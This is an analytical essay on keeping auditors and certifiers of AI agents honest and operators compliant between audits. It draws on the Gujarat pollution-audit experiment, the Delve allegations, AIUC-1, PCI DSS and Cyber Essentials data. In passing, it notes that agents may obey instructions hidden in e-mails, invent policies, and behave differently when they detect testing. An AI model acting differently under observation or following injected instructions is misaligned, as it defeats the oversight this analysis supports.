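Suppose an auditor makes $10,000 of profit from each client every year, and a client that fails its audit will go elsewhere. If the auditor values next year's income at 90% of this year's, reporting a lapse costs it $90,000 in future profit. If staying quiet carries a 2% chance of being found out, and discovery would ruin the firm, an auditor with 10 clients faces an expected loss of only $18,000, so it does better to stay quiet. An auditor with 50 clients faces an expected loss of $90,000, the same amount it would lose by reporting, so it gains nothing by staying quiet.

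In Saak's model, a profit on each audit keeps an independent monitor careful. The same profit can also make the auditor afraid of upsetting its client. The auditor will report what it finds only if it fears exposure more than it fears upsetting the client, and with a 2% chance of exposure it often won't.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on their clients comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and a false report could cost the firm its licence and void its reports on other factories.

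Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the audit system had largely broken down. Auditors and factories told them that a report could cost as little as $200. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

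The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories over two years. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers based auditors' pay on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

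Near the end of the second year, engineers also re-checked factories that had stayed in the usual system. The table compares the engineers' readings with the auditors'. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they come from regression estimates.

| Readings | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
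| Airborne particles: just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The reform cut this to 5 points, but auditors still reported some false results, placing far too many particle readings just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories in the reformed system. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore can't explain the change.

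Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, with emissions averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The margin of error runs from almost nothing to 0.41. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. Some of it depends on a few extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

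The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit. If a certifier revoked certificates only for the worst lapses, honest audits of AI agents would probably improve compliance mainly among the operators with those lapses. Honest audits would have very little effect in a scheme like TRUSTe's, which almost never revoked a certificate.

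Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water, though they describe these numbers as far from definitive. They add that two years may be too short to see whether the engineers doing the re-checks would start colluding with the auditors.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy bonuses, because the reformed group was subject to all four. Two patterns suggest that the bonuses and re-checks each had an effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, while reports from the other factories showed no such jump. At the end of that year, engineers first re-checked factories in the usual system. Audit firms that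 had recently had a client re-checked then reported more accurately at factories in that system, probably because they realised that engineers might re-check those factories too. However, the researchers hadn't randomised the timing of the bonuses or designed the experiment to test the re-checks alone.

Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, re-checks and higher fees depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and not audit properly. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with re-checks. A randomly assigned auditor can't do the work properly if its fee doesn't cover the cost.

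Some of this would be hard to do with software. A pollution reading is a number that an engineer can measure again a few days later by the same method. An AI agent might be running on a new model by then, so the certifier would need a preserved copy of the tested version. Much of a software audit also involves judgement, for example about whether human approvals are meaningful.

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so two honest audits of the same agent won't match exactly. If an agent fails 2% of 1,000 tests, an audit will find about 20 failures on average, but two honest audits could easily differ by 12. An auditor that reported only 10 failures might therefore escape notice. If it did the same for 20 clients, it would report about 200 failures where re-checks found about 400, and that gap is far larger than chance would explain. A certifier should judge auditors on their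 results across many clients.

The law required Gujarat's factories to have an audit, although around 30% submitted none in a typical year. An AI operator, by contrast, can leave a voluntary scheme if it dislikes its assigned auditor. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, many more than can audit against AIUC-1.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software to automate getting security reports and certificates. It raised money at a $300 million valuation in July 2025, according to Analytics Drift. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve claimed more than 1,500 customers and sold packages for as little as $6,000–15,000. The packages could include a SOC 2 Type 2 report, ISO 27001 certification and help with American health privacy rules.

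On 18 March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), accused the company in *Delve* of faking compliance. DeepDelver alleged that the company fabricated evidence, wrote the conclusions that audit firms then approved without a proper examination, and told clients they had met every requirement when it had skipped major ones. DeepDelver also alleged that auditors presented as American were Indian "certification mills".

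The accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet containing hundreds of clients' draft reports, according to ComplianceHub. DeepDelver claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8% identical, including their grammatical errors. Ten days later a person described as a Delve employee gave DeepDelver screenshots and videos, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the accusations misleading, and that the company attributed the similar wording to standard industry templates.

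Templates could account for a lot of shared text, especially in drafts. They wouldn't explain identical test results for companies with different systems, or conclusions Delve wrote before an auditor examined the evidence. The important question is therefore what the auditors did between receiving the drafts and signing the reports, and counting matching words can't answer it.

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, and Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that they had "parted ways". According to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*, Insight Partners, which had led the 2025 investment, also distanced itself. The customers Wispr Flow, 11x and Lovable announced that they were moving to rival platforms. (Lovable also holds an AIUC-1 certificate.) These decisions show a loss of confidence but don't establish that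 the accusations are true, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them.

Whatever happened at Delve, compliance platforms can make auditors more dependent on a single source of work. If an auditor earns $5,000 per report and one platform sends it 200 clients a year, upsetting the platform puts $1 million a year at risk, while upsetting one client risks only $5,000. The platform attracts customers by promising speed and low prices. Automation may reduce the cost of collecting evidence, but Gujarat's cheap pollution reports are a reason to ask whether a low fee covers a real examination.

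### How the accounting profession responded

The AICPA is the accountants' institute that sets the criteria for SOC 2. In February 2026, before the Delve accusations, its Journal of Accountancy warned that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the credibility of such work. In April, the institute's ethics staff warned about the risks of working with software platforms, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*.

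In May the AICPA gave new guidance to its peer reviewers, accountants who check the quality of other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* lists identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures for different clients as one warning sign. An audit that ignores a client's particular risks in this way doesn't meet professional standards, even if nobody intended to deceive. The guidance doesn't mention Delve.

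Reviewers sometimes looked at only one SOC 2 file, which can't reveal copying between clients. Under the guidance, they should now respond to signs of elevated risk, such as unrealistically short timelines. They might pick about five audits led by different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's.

Checking five files is likely to catch widespread copying, but not occasional copying. If half of a firm's reports come from one template, a random sample of five has an 81% chance of including at least two of them. If a fifth do, the chance is 26%.

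A firm that fails its peer review may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review completed audits. The AICPA also planned, from June, to contact reviewers early in the process when the firm under review does SOC 2 work. In some cases an expert checks the peer reviewer's conclusions, which helps if accountants are reluctant to criticise other accountants.

The AICPA is also working on two sets of rule changes. One would revise the SOC 2 criteria, which list what a company's controls should achieve. The criteria date from 2017 and were still in force in August, according to Tevora (2026). KPMG expects the revision to streamline them and cover newer technology such as AI.

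The other proposal would change how accountants carry out and report on many kinds of examinations, Bramwell (2026) reported in February in *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*. In *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, Bright Defense expects it to affect how auditors assess risks and evidence. But Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* gives an effective date of June 2029 or later, so it won't help buyers soon. Better criteria and methods could improve a careful auditor's work, but the company would still choose and pay the auditor.

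### AIUC and the comparison with credit ratings

Operators seeking an AIUC-1 certificate for an AI agent choose their own auditor, but AIUC itself tests the agent. This limits what an operator gains from a lenient auditor. However, AIUC also writes the standard, issues the certificate and sells related insurance, so it would be a bigger problem if AIUC were lenient than if an auditor were.

AIUC earns money when operators certify. Its co-founder Rune Kvist said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Underwriting Superintelligence* that operators pay a yearly fee, and he broadly confirmed a range of five to six figures. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, disclosed that he had invested in AIUC.

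AIUC has other ties to its customers. In the interview, co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that AIUC had helped its smallest customer, then a company of two or three people, put the required security measures in place and fix problems found in testing. AIUC was therefore assessing work it had helped to do. Companies that build agents also contribute to the standard, including Intercom, whose agent Fin holds a certificate. These companies know which safeguards work, but they benefit from requirements they can already meet. AIUC also consults academics and corporate buyers, which should partly offset this.

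Critics see a conflict of interest. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser compares operators paying their auditors to bond issuers paying agencies to rate their bonds. Issuers could take their business to an agency that gave better ratings, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser also cites Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict at every step.

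Research on ratings supports the concern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

An issuer could get a rating from a rival agency, but an operator can't get an AIUC-1 certificate from a rival certifier. The operator could switch to another scheme, but AIUC-1 differs enough from the alternatives that buyers might notice. The pressure would increase if competitors launched similar certificates for agents.

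Kvist argues that insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". Moody's, he says, risked losing trust but faced no direct financial loss when the bonds it rated went bad. AIUC would lose money if it certified bad agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, describes the AIUC-1 standard as modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's ratings, which is a little awkward given his criticism of Moody's.

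### How much of the losses falls on AIUC

Other companies appear to bear most of the risk. In the interview, published in late 2025, Dattani said that AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, like Armilla, with partner insurers paying the claims. AIUC's pay would depend on the insurers' profits from the policies, so it would earn much less or nothing if losses were large. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's statement that other insurers back its policies, which cover losses of up to $50 million.

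A commission tied to the insurer's profits gives AIUC some reason to be strict, but it can easily be too small to outweigh the fee for certifying a careless operator. Suppose AIUC keeps $30,000 of a certification fee after paying for the tests, and mistakenly certifies the careless refund-agent operator from the earlier insurance example as careful. The insurer then charges a premium of $25,000 for expected losses of $80,000, and loses $55,000 a year on average. If AIUC receives 20% of the insurer's profit, its commission falls by $11,000, well below the $30,000 it keeps from the fee. AIUC would need a share of at least 55% to lose money on the certificate.

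Even this assumes the operator buys the insurance. Dattani thinks almost every valuable AI product needs outside testing, but that insurance might be limited to riskier uses. If only half of the careless operators that AIUC certified bought cover, the average loss would be $27,500 per certificate. AIUC would then profit from certifying them even if it bore the whole loss. It also has little direct reason to worry about failures the policy excludes, or about harm to people who can't claim.

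The commission also cannot fall below zero. If a bad year has eliminated the insurer's profit, AIUC loses no further commission by certifying another careless operator.

Kvist argues more convincingly that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses and it would go out of business. The threat of losing all future insurance business could matter more to AIUC than the fee from any one certificate, much as the threat of revocation can keep an operator compliant.

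But the threat depends on insurers noticing in time. Suppose each careless operator's expected loss of $80,000 comes from a 4% chance each year of a $2 million accident. Ten such operators would have no accidents in about two years out of three, and until one happened, insuring them would look very profitable. Meanwhile, AIUC could use the fees and its investors' money to grow. It has raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

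The founders' reply is therefore most convincing when nearly every certified operator buys insurance through AIUC, AIUC keeps a large share of the profits and losses, and the insurers check its work without waiting for claims. AIUC could strengthen the reply by publishing how many certified operators are insured, how its commission works and how much of each loss it bears. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* mentions commissions that depend on losses, but only as a possibility.

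### What the remedies would cost

Gujarat's reform and the experience of financial markets give some idea of how to make auditors and certifiers more independent.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning auditors at random | New auditors must learn each operator's system | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Paying auditors from a pooled fund | Administration, and fees high enough for proper work | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
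| Re-checking a random sample | Repeated tests and preserved versions | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package, with weak signs of its own effect |
| Making auditors liable | Higher fees and more cautious reports | Severe penalties on paper failed in Gujarat |
| Separating testing from sales | Duplicated staff and less sharing of data | Indirect evidence from credit ratings |

Re-checks look like the best place to start. If a re-check costs as much as a $50,000 audit, repeating one in five adds $10,000 per operator, and automated tests would make it cheaper. Re-checks are especially good at catching an auditor that neglects all its clients. If an auditor copies 30 reports, and a re-check would expose a copied report 90% of the time, re-checking one in five leaves the auditor about a 0.3% chance of escaping. An auditor that does a favour for one important client would escape 82% of the time,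 so the penalty for a single favour has to be much larger.

AIUC already observes auditors to some extent. According to Sensiba, an auditor must complete a "witness audit" before it receives full accreditation. But an auditor is likely to be careful while being watched. The re-checks in Gujarat, by contrast, were unannounced and continued throughout the experiment.

Random assignment would prevent operators from picking lenient auditors. Requiring them to change auditors every few years might not, because Gujarat had a three-year limit before the reform and false reports were still common. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings, which makes sense for AI because software is complicated to learn. If a new auditor needs $10,000 of extra work to understand an agent, assigning one every three years would add about $3,300 a year.

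Pooled fees would be easy for AIUC to administer, since it already decides which firms may audit. The operator would pay AIUC a fixed price, and AIUC would pay the auditor regardless of the result. Without random assignment, pooling fees would achieve less, because the auditor would still want the operator to choose it again. A rule that only forbids fees from depending on the result has the same weakness. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to require payment up front, but issuers still chose which agency to pay.

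Unlike the other remedies, liability would let an injured customer recover money from a negligent auditor. But in Gujarat the threat of losing a licence had little effect while hardly anyone checked the reports. A small audit firm could also go bankrupt before paying a large claim. Liability therefore seems more useful alongside re-checks than in place of them.

The evidence for separating testing from sales comes from a study of one rating agency. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two of the agency's teams that assessed complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. AIUC could put its testers in a separate unit whose pay doesn't depend on certificates or policies sold. A complete split would have a bigger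 drawback, because insurers use the test results to set prices.

None of the re-checks on auditors would show whether AIUC is too lenient, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. The insurers that pay the claims are in a good position to check those tests. AgentInsured says that in Armilla's arrangement with Chaucer, a Lloyd's insurer, Chaucer bears the risk and may audit Armilla's decisions. AIUC's insurance partners could go further and have an independent laboratory repeat the tests on a random fifth of the agents they insure. Someone else would have to pay for checking agents certified without insurance.

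## Whether certified operators stay compliant between audits

Even a thorough and honest audit checks an agent only at the time of the audit. An operator that passes in March can stop following its controls in April, and buyers may not find out until the following March. Certificates for AI agents are too new to show how often this happens, but some older security schemes have years of data.

### Payment card security

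Card companies require businesses that handle card details to follow PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Its twelve main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over the internet and regularly testing systems for weaknesses. Businesses have a formal assessment once a year, and some have an interim one several months earlier. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* tracks how many met every requirement at the interim assessment. Nearly all of these businesses had previously passed a formal assessment, so most of those that failed had fallen out of compliance since then.

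| Year | Organisations meeting every requirement | Required controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Earlier results were worse. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) gives 11.1% for 2013, up from 7.5% the year before. Digital Transactions reported an 80% failure rate from Verizon's 2015 edition. The 2023 figure appears to be the latest, and Verizon still uses it in its guide *PCI DSS requirements for banks*.

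The sharp fall in 2023 comes from a small sample. The main percentages for that year are all consistent with a total of 63 organisations, nine of which met every requirement, so the full compliance rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 25% after allowing for sampling error. The database used to grow by about 400 assessments a year, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. Verizon thinks that preparing for a new version of the standard also distracted companies in 2023.

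The sample isn't random either. Six assessment firms, including Verizon, supplied the data. Verizon doesn't know what share of the world's assessments the data covers and acknowledges that "bias undoubtedly exists". It also sells help with compliance, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. Some companies may treat the interim assessment as a rehearsal and not try hard to prepare for it. These are good reasons not to apply the 14.3% to AI operators. But even in the best year, when the sample was probably much larger, about 45% of organisations failed.

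Most organisations met most of the standard. Assessors checked roughly 450 detailed requirements per organisation in 2023, and the average organisation missed about 20. Among the main requirements, full compliance was highest for encrypting card data in transit (90.5% of organisations) and lowest for regular security testing (47.6%). Encryption mostly keeps working once it is set up, whereas each new test takes new effort. Written policies also last well. Only 3% of the controls on having a policy for suppliers' default settings were missing, compared with 25% of those on keeping an up-to-date list of systems. An AI operator's list of its agent's tools and permissions could go out of date in the same way.

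Failures also tend to occur together. If meeting each of the twelve main requirements were independent of meeting the others, only about 1% of organisations would have met them all in 2023, but 14% did. Some organisations are therefore much better than others at keeping their controls in place, and a certifier could learn a lot from one failed check about where to look for more.

Many companies seem to do their security work shortly before it is checked. Security Magazine (2015), citing Reuters, reported that most companies tended to upgrade their security only as the annual check approached. Security Management's *Payment Problems* describes companies that put off scanning for weaknesses until the month before they need a clean scan, and then find problems too complicated to fix in time.

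Even a certificate for taking card payments, which is worth a lot to most businesses, doesn't guarantee year-round compliance. A likely reason is that a company that fails an interim check can fix the problems before the formal one and lose nothing.

These lapses may matter for security. Verizon found that no breached organisation it had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach, according to PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security*. However, investigators search much harder after a breach, and they might well have found a missing control at many companies that weren't breached if they had searched those as thoroughly.

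### Cyber Essentials and ISO certificates

Insurance claims can show how certificate holders fare throughout the year. The best-known figures come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year.

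The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It also cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. When the evaluation came out, a minister said that newer data put the difference at 92%, according to The Record.

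Careful organisations may be more likely to get certified. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and each year careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim and careless ones 8%. If 95% of holders are careful but only 20% of other organisations are, holders will make claims at a rate of 1.35% and the others at 6.6%, so the holders' rate will be about 80% lower. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, so holders could easily be an unusual group. Many holders said in the survey that they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway.

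Still, for self-selection to explain the whole difference, careful organisations would have to be far more likely than careless ones to get certified. The controls also seem to work. An earlier study that DSIT cites found that they dealt with 99% of the weaknesses an attacker could exploit over the internet. Certification probably prevents some claims, but the data don't show how many.

A better test would use organisations that had little choice about certifying, such as the 35% in the survey that said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it. If these organisations also made far fewer claims than similar uncertified ones, self-selection would be a weaker explanation. Insurers could also count claims by months since certification. A steady rise towards the renewal date would suggest that holders become less careful after they pass.

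The survey answers are less useful. Among certificate holders, 91% said the scheme had made them more confident about reducing security risks, but organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security. Only 8% of holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage their suppliers, and 57% couldn't tell.

Studies of ISO certificates look more directly at what companies do after they pass. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) examined facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Some put the standard into practice much better than others and had better environmental results. "Decoupling" means getting the certificate without really following the standard. For example, a facility might update its records just before the auditor arrives and neglect them for the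 rest of the year. The study doesn't prove that the standard caused the better results, because well-managed facilities may be better both at following standards and at controlling pollution. But all these facilities held the same certificate, so a customer couldn't have used it to tell which ones followed the standard well.

DSIT's survey also included 53 organisations that were certified to the security standard ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five basic controls. This suggests that a certified management system can leave basic precautions undone, which is a reason to test AI agents as well as audit their operators' procedures. It isn't evidence that the organisations lapsed, since they had never promised to meet all five controls.

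### Announced and unannounced audits

If operators prepare for audits and relax afterwards, the certifier can make audits harder to predict. The operator in the main example saves $30,000 a year by neglecting the standard and would lose $540,000 if the certifier permanently revoked its certificate. If it needs two months to prepare for an audit and knows the date, it can neglect the standard for the other ten months, save $25,000, and still pass.

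If the auditor instead comes once a year, unannounced, on a random day, the visit has an 83% chance of falling in the ten months of neglect. An auditor that finds half of all lapses would then have a 42% chance of catching this one, so the operator's expected loss would be $225,000. Neglect would no longer make financial sense for the operator, and the certifier would pay for the same number of audits.

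Even with one random audit per calendar year, an operator audited in February knows it won't be audited again before January. If it can drop and restore its controls quickly, it can save about $14,000 in an average year with no risk of an audit during that time. The certifier can remove this safe period by giving every month the same one-in-twelve chance of an audit, regardless of when the last one took place. Operators would still average one audit a year, but they would have none in about 35% of years and more than one in about 26%.

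*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyses the choice between random and scheduled inspections. In its model, a firm wants a reputation for quality, and inspections both give it a reason to keep quality up and show other people how good the quality is. If the main problem is getting the firm to make an effort, inspections should come at random, with the same chance at every moment. With a fixed schedule, the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away.

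If audits matter mainly for the information they provide, they should follow a regular schedule. An inspector learns little by returning after a week, but a two-year gap leaves everyone unsure whether the operator still complies. With one audit every 52 weeks, a buyer who checks at a random time will find that the last audit was 26 weeks ago on average. With random audits at the same average rate, it will have been about 52 weeks, because a buyer is more likely to check during a long gap than a short one.

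The timing of audits affects how long faults last. Suppose an operator changes its agent once a week, and each change has a 1% chance of breaking something the certificate covers. If every audit finds all the faults and the operator fixes them immediately, the agent will be out of compliance 22% of the time under a fixed annual schedule and 34% of the time under random audits that average one a year. Random audits are better at deterring deliberate neglect, but in this example they take longer to catch accidental faults.

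Baxi's proposed random audits fall in between, because they become more likely as time passes. With monthly draws and an average of one audit a year, an operator has about a 6% chance of being audited in the first three months after the last audit, compared with 23% if the chance were the same every month. The rising chance avoids pointless repeat visits, but it leaves the operator freer to neglect the standard right after passing.

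A certifier of AI agents could test every agent on a fixed schedule, as AIUC-1 requires each quarter, and also check the operator's conduct at random. The random checks could take place at the annual audit, without a surprise visit. The auditor would choose random dates from the past year and ask for the agent's settings and logs from those days. If the operator had dropped a control for one month, 12 random dates would have a 65% chance of including that month, and 30 dates a 93% chance. This works only if the operator can't alter old records, so it should send copies of them, or at least their digital fingerprints, to a third party as the records are created.

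A schedule also achieves nothing unless the certifier keeps to it, which TRUSTe didn't when it skipped over 1,000 recertifications.

### How an agent falls out of compliance by accident

The compliance condition assumes that the operator decides to lapse, but an AI agent can stop meeting the standard without anyone making that decision. The model's supplier might release an update that slightly changes how the model follows instructions. An engineer might give the refund agent access to the whole customer database to fix an urgent complaint, then forget to revoke it. Someone might shorten the prompt to save money and delete the sentence that caps refunds.

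If an operator changes a certified agent once a week, and each change has a 1% chance of breaking a certification requirement, the agent has a 41% chance of falling out of compliance within a year, even if the operator is not careless by ordinary standards.

An agent can also stop meeting the standard without changing, if attackers get better. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, and that new uses and vulnerabilities appear at a similar pace. A one-year certificate would span about three doublings. An agent that resisted every attack its testers knew at certification may be easy to fool before the certificate expires.

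Larger penalties do little about accidental faults except encourage operators to look for them. In card security, Verizon sensibly regards some failures of individual controls as inevitable but thinks they should be brief. A certifier could likewise judge operators on how quickly they find and repair faults.

Operators won't report faults between audits if they lose the certificate for doing so. For example, an operator that notices its agent's refund cap is missing can restore it within an hour, and an auditor would probably never know. The certifier could promise not to punish faults that the operator reports and repairs within, say, two weeks, while punishing concealment severely. The promise shouldn't cover faults the operator introduced on purpose, although these may be difficult to tell apart from accidental ones.

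### What should trigger a new test

Testing only on fixed dates wastes money when nothing has changed and catches changes too late. Baxi's scheme would detect a swapped model by keeping a digital fingerprint of the agent's architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But the fingerprint doesn't cover the prompt, the connected tools or the permissions, which the operator of a refund agent changes most often. An operator that rents its model from a supplier may not be able to fingerprint the weights.

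Adding prompts, tools and permissions to the fingerprint would close the gap but create another problem. If every change cancelled the certificate, an agent that changed weekly would almost never have one. The response should depend on how much the change could matter. For the refund agent, a reasonable set of rules might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, or a supplier's update to the current one | Full tests by outsiders before customers use it |
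| New tool or wider permission | Outside tests of that tool, including attempts to exceed its limits |
| Change to the main prompt or a safeguard | Automatic rerun of a standard set of tests, with outside tests if results get worse |
| Unusual rise in complaints or blocked actions | Targeted audit |
| New kind of attack | Tests of that attack on every certified agent |
| None of these for three months | Routine quarterly test |

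AIUC-1's examples of changes that need the operator's formal approval cover several of these events. But one example, a 10% shift in evaluation results, could miss a gradual decline. If the operator compares each version only with the previous one, four successive 9% drops would leave the agent scoring 31% below the certified version without ever reaching the threshold. Operators should instead compare every version with the one that the outside testers examined.

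The supplier's updates are the hardest to detect, because the operator may not know about them. A supplier could help by giving each version a fixed name and warning customers before withdrawing it. Otherwise, the operator can run the same short set of tests every day and look for a sudden change in the results.

Management system audits also examine procedures for handling changes. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a vendor holds ISO/IEC 42001 as well as AIUC-1, since either one alone gives an incomplete picture of the vendor's governance.

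### What tests and logs can show, and what they cost

Quarterly tests are good at finding large changes in how an agent behaves, such as a new model that starts obeying instructions hidden in e-mails. Smaller changes are harder to detect. Suppose testers run 900 tests each quarter, about as many as KPMG's platform faced in total, and the agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. The testers would expect 9 failures in the first quarter and 18 in the second, but chance alone can produce a gap of that size. At the usual significance level, they would miss the change more than half the time.

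Using the same tests each quarter makes small changes in the agent easier to see, but also lets the operator tune the agent to pass them. New tests prevent this, though a worse score might then only mean that the questions were harder. Keeping some tests fixed and secret while changing others seems best. AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so an agent may behave differently in tests than in use.

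Logs record what the agent did with real customers. They can show every refund above the limit, every use of an unapproved tool, and the exact time someone changed a permission. They can also show whether employees review the agent's actions before approving them. An employee who approves 400 refunds in an hour, or one every nine seconds, probably isn't reading them.

Other failures are hard to see in logs. When the agent invents a refund policy, the log contains an ordinary, polite sentence, and only someone who knows the shop's real policy will notice the error. Logs also omit actions the operator didn't record, and they contain customers' personal information, which limits how much an outside auditor should see.

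The value of more frequent testing depends on how much harm an unnoticed fault does. Suppose the faults in the weekly example cost customers $2,000 for each week they go unnoticed, and a test always finds them.

| Testing | Average weeks out of compliance per year | Cost of faults per year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | 11.5 | $23,000 |
| Quarterly | 3.3 | $6,500 |
| Monthly | 1.1 | $2,200 |

Testing quarterly instead of annually saves about $16,500 a year, so it is worthwhile if each of the three extra tests costs less than $5,500. Testing monthly instead of quarterly saves another $4,300, which is worthwhile only if the eight further tests cost less than about $530 each. That limit rules out much human work but probably not automatic tests. A fault in an agent that moves a bank's money might cost a hundred times as much, in which case even expensive monthly tests would save more than they cost.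 An agent that only quotes opening hours may not need quarterly tests.

### How to read a scheme's revocation record

A certifier's record of suspensions and revocations is the most direct evidence of whether lapses have consequences. But a clean record is very weak evidence when a scheme is young. If 20 operators had each held a certificate for a year without a revocation, the true revocation rate could still be as high as 14% a year. The record would also look the same whether the certifier was strict and its customers careful or the certifier never revoked certificates at all.

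TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in ten years. This suggested weak enforcement because the scheme had a long record and Edelman had separate evidence that some members were untrustworthy. Judging a certifier of AI agents the same way would require a long record and an independent estimate of how many operators lapse, perhaps from re-checks of a random sample. If re-checks found serious lapses at 10% of operators and the certifier had revoked no certificates, buyers would have good reason to distrust the certificate.

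Revocation counts also leave out some operators that broke the rules, because a certifier that finds a lapse might let the operator withdraw or let its certificate expire. Some turnover is normal, though. Cyber Essentials had an implied renewal rate of 85% in a recent quarter, according to CyberSmart, and organisations have innocent reasons not to renew, such as the end of a government contract. Certifiers should therefore publish withdrawals, expired certificates and reductions in scope along with revocations, and say whether an investigation was open at the time.

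A single accident involving a certified agent doesn't prove that its operator lapsed, because no standard prevents every error and heavily used agents will have more accidents. Whether the operator complied depends on whether the agent was the version the testers had examined and whether the required controls were working. The certifier's response also matters. Suspending the certificate until new tests were complete could even increase confidence in the scheme.

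A lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence of compliance. Most customers who receive a wrong answer never find out, and those who do rarely go to the press. If each serious error had a 1% chance of becoming public, an agent could make 50 of them and there would still be a 61% chance that none became public. Requiring operators to report serious errors to the certifier would give a much better count, if auditors checked the reports against the logs.
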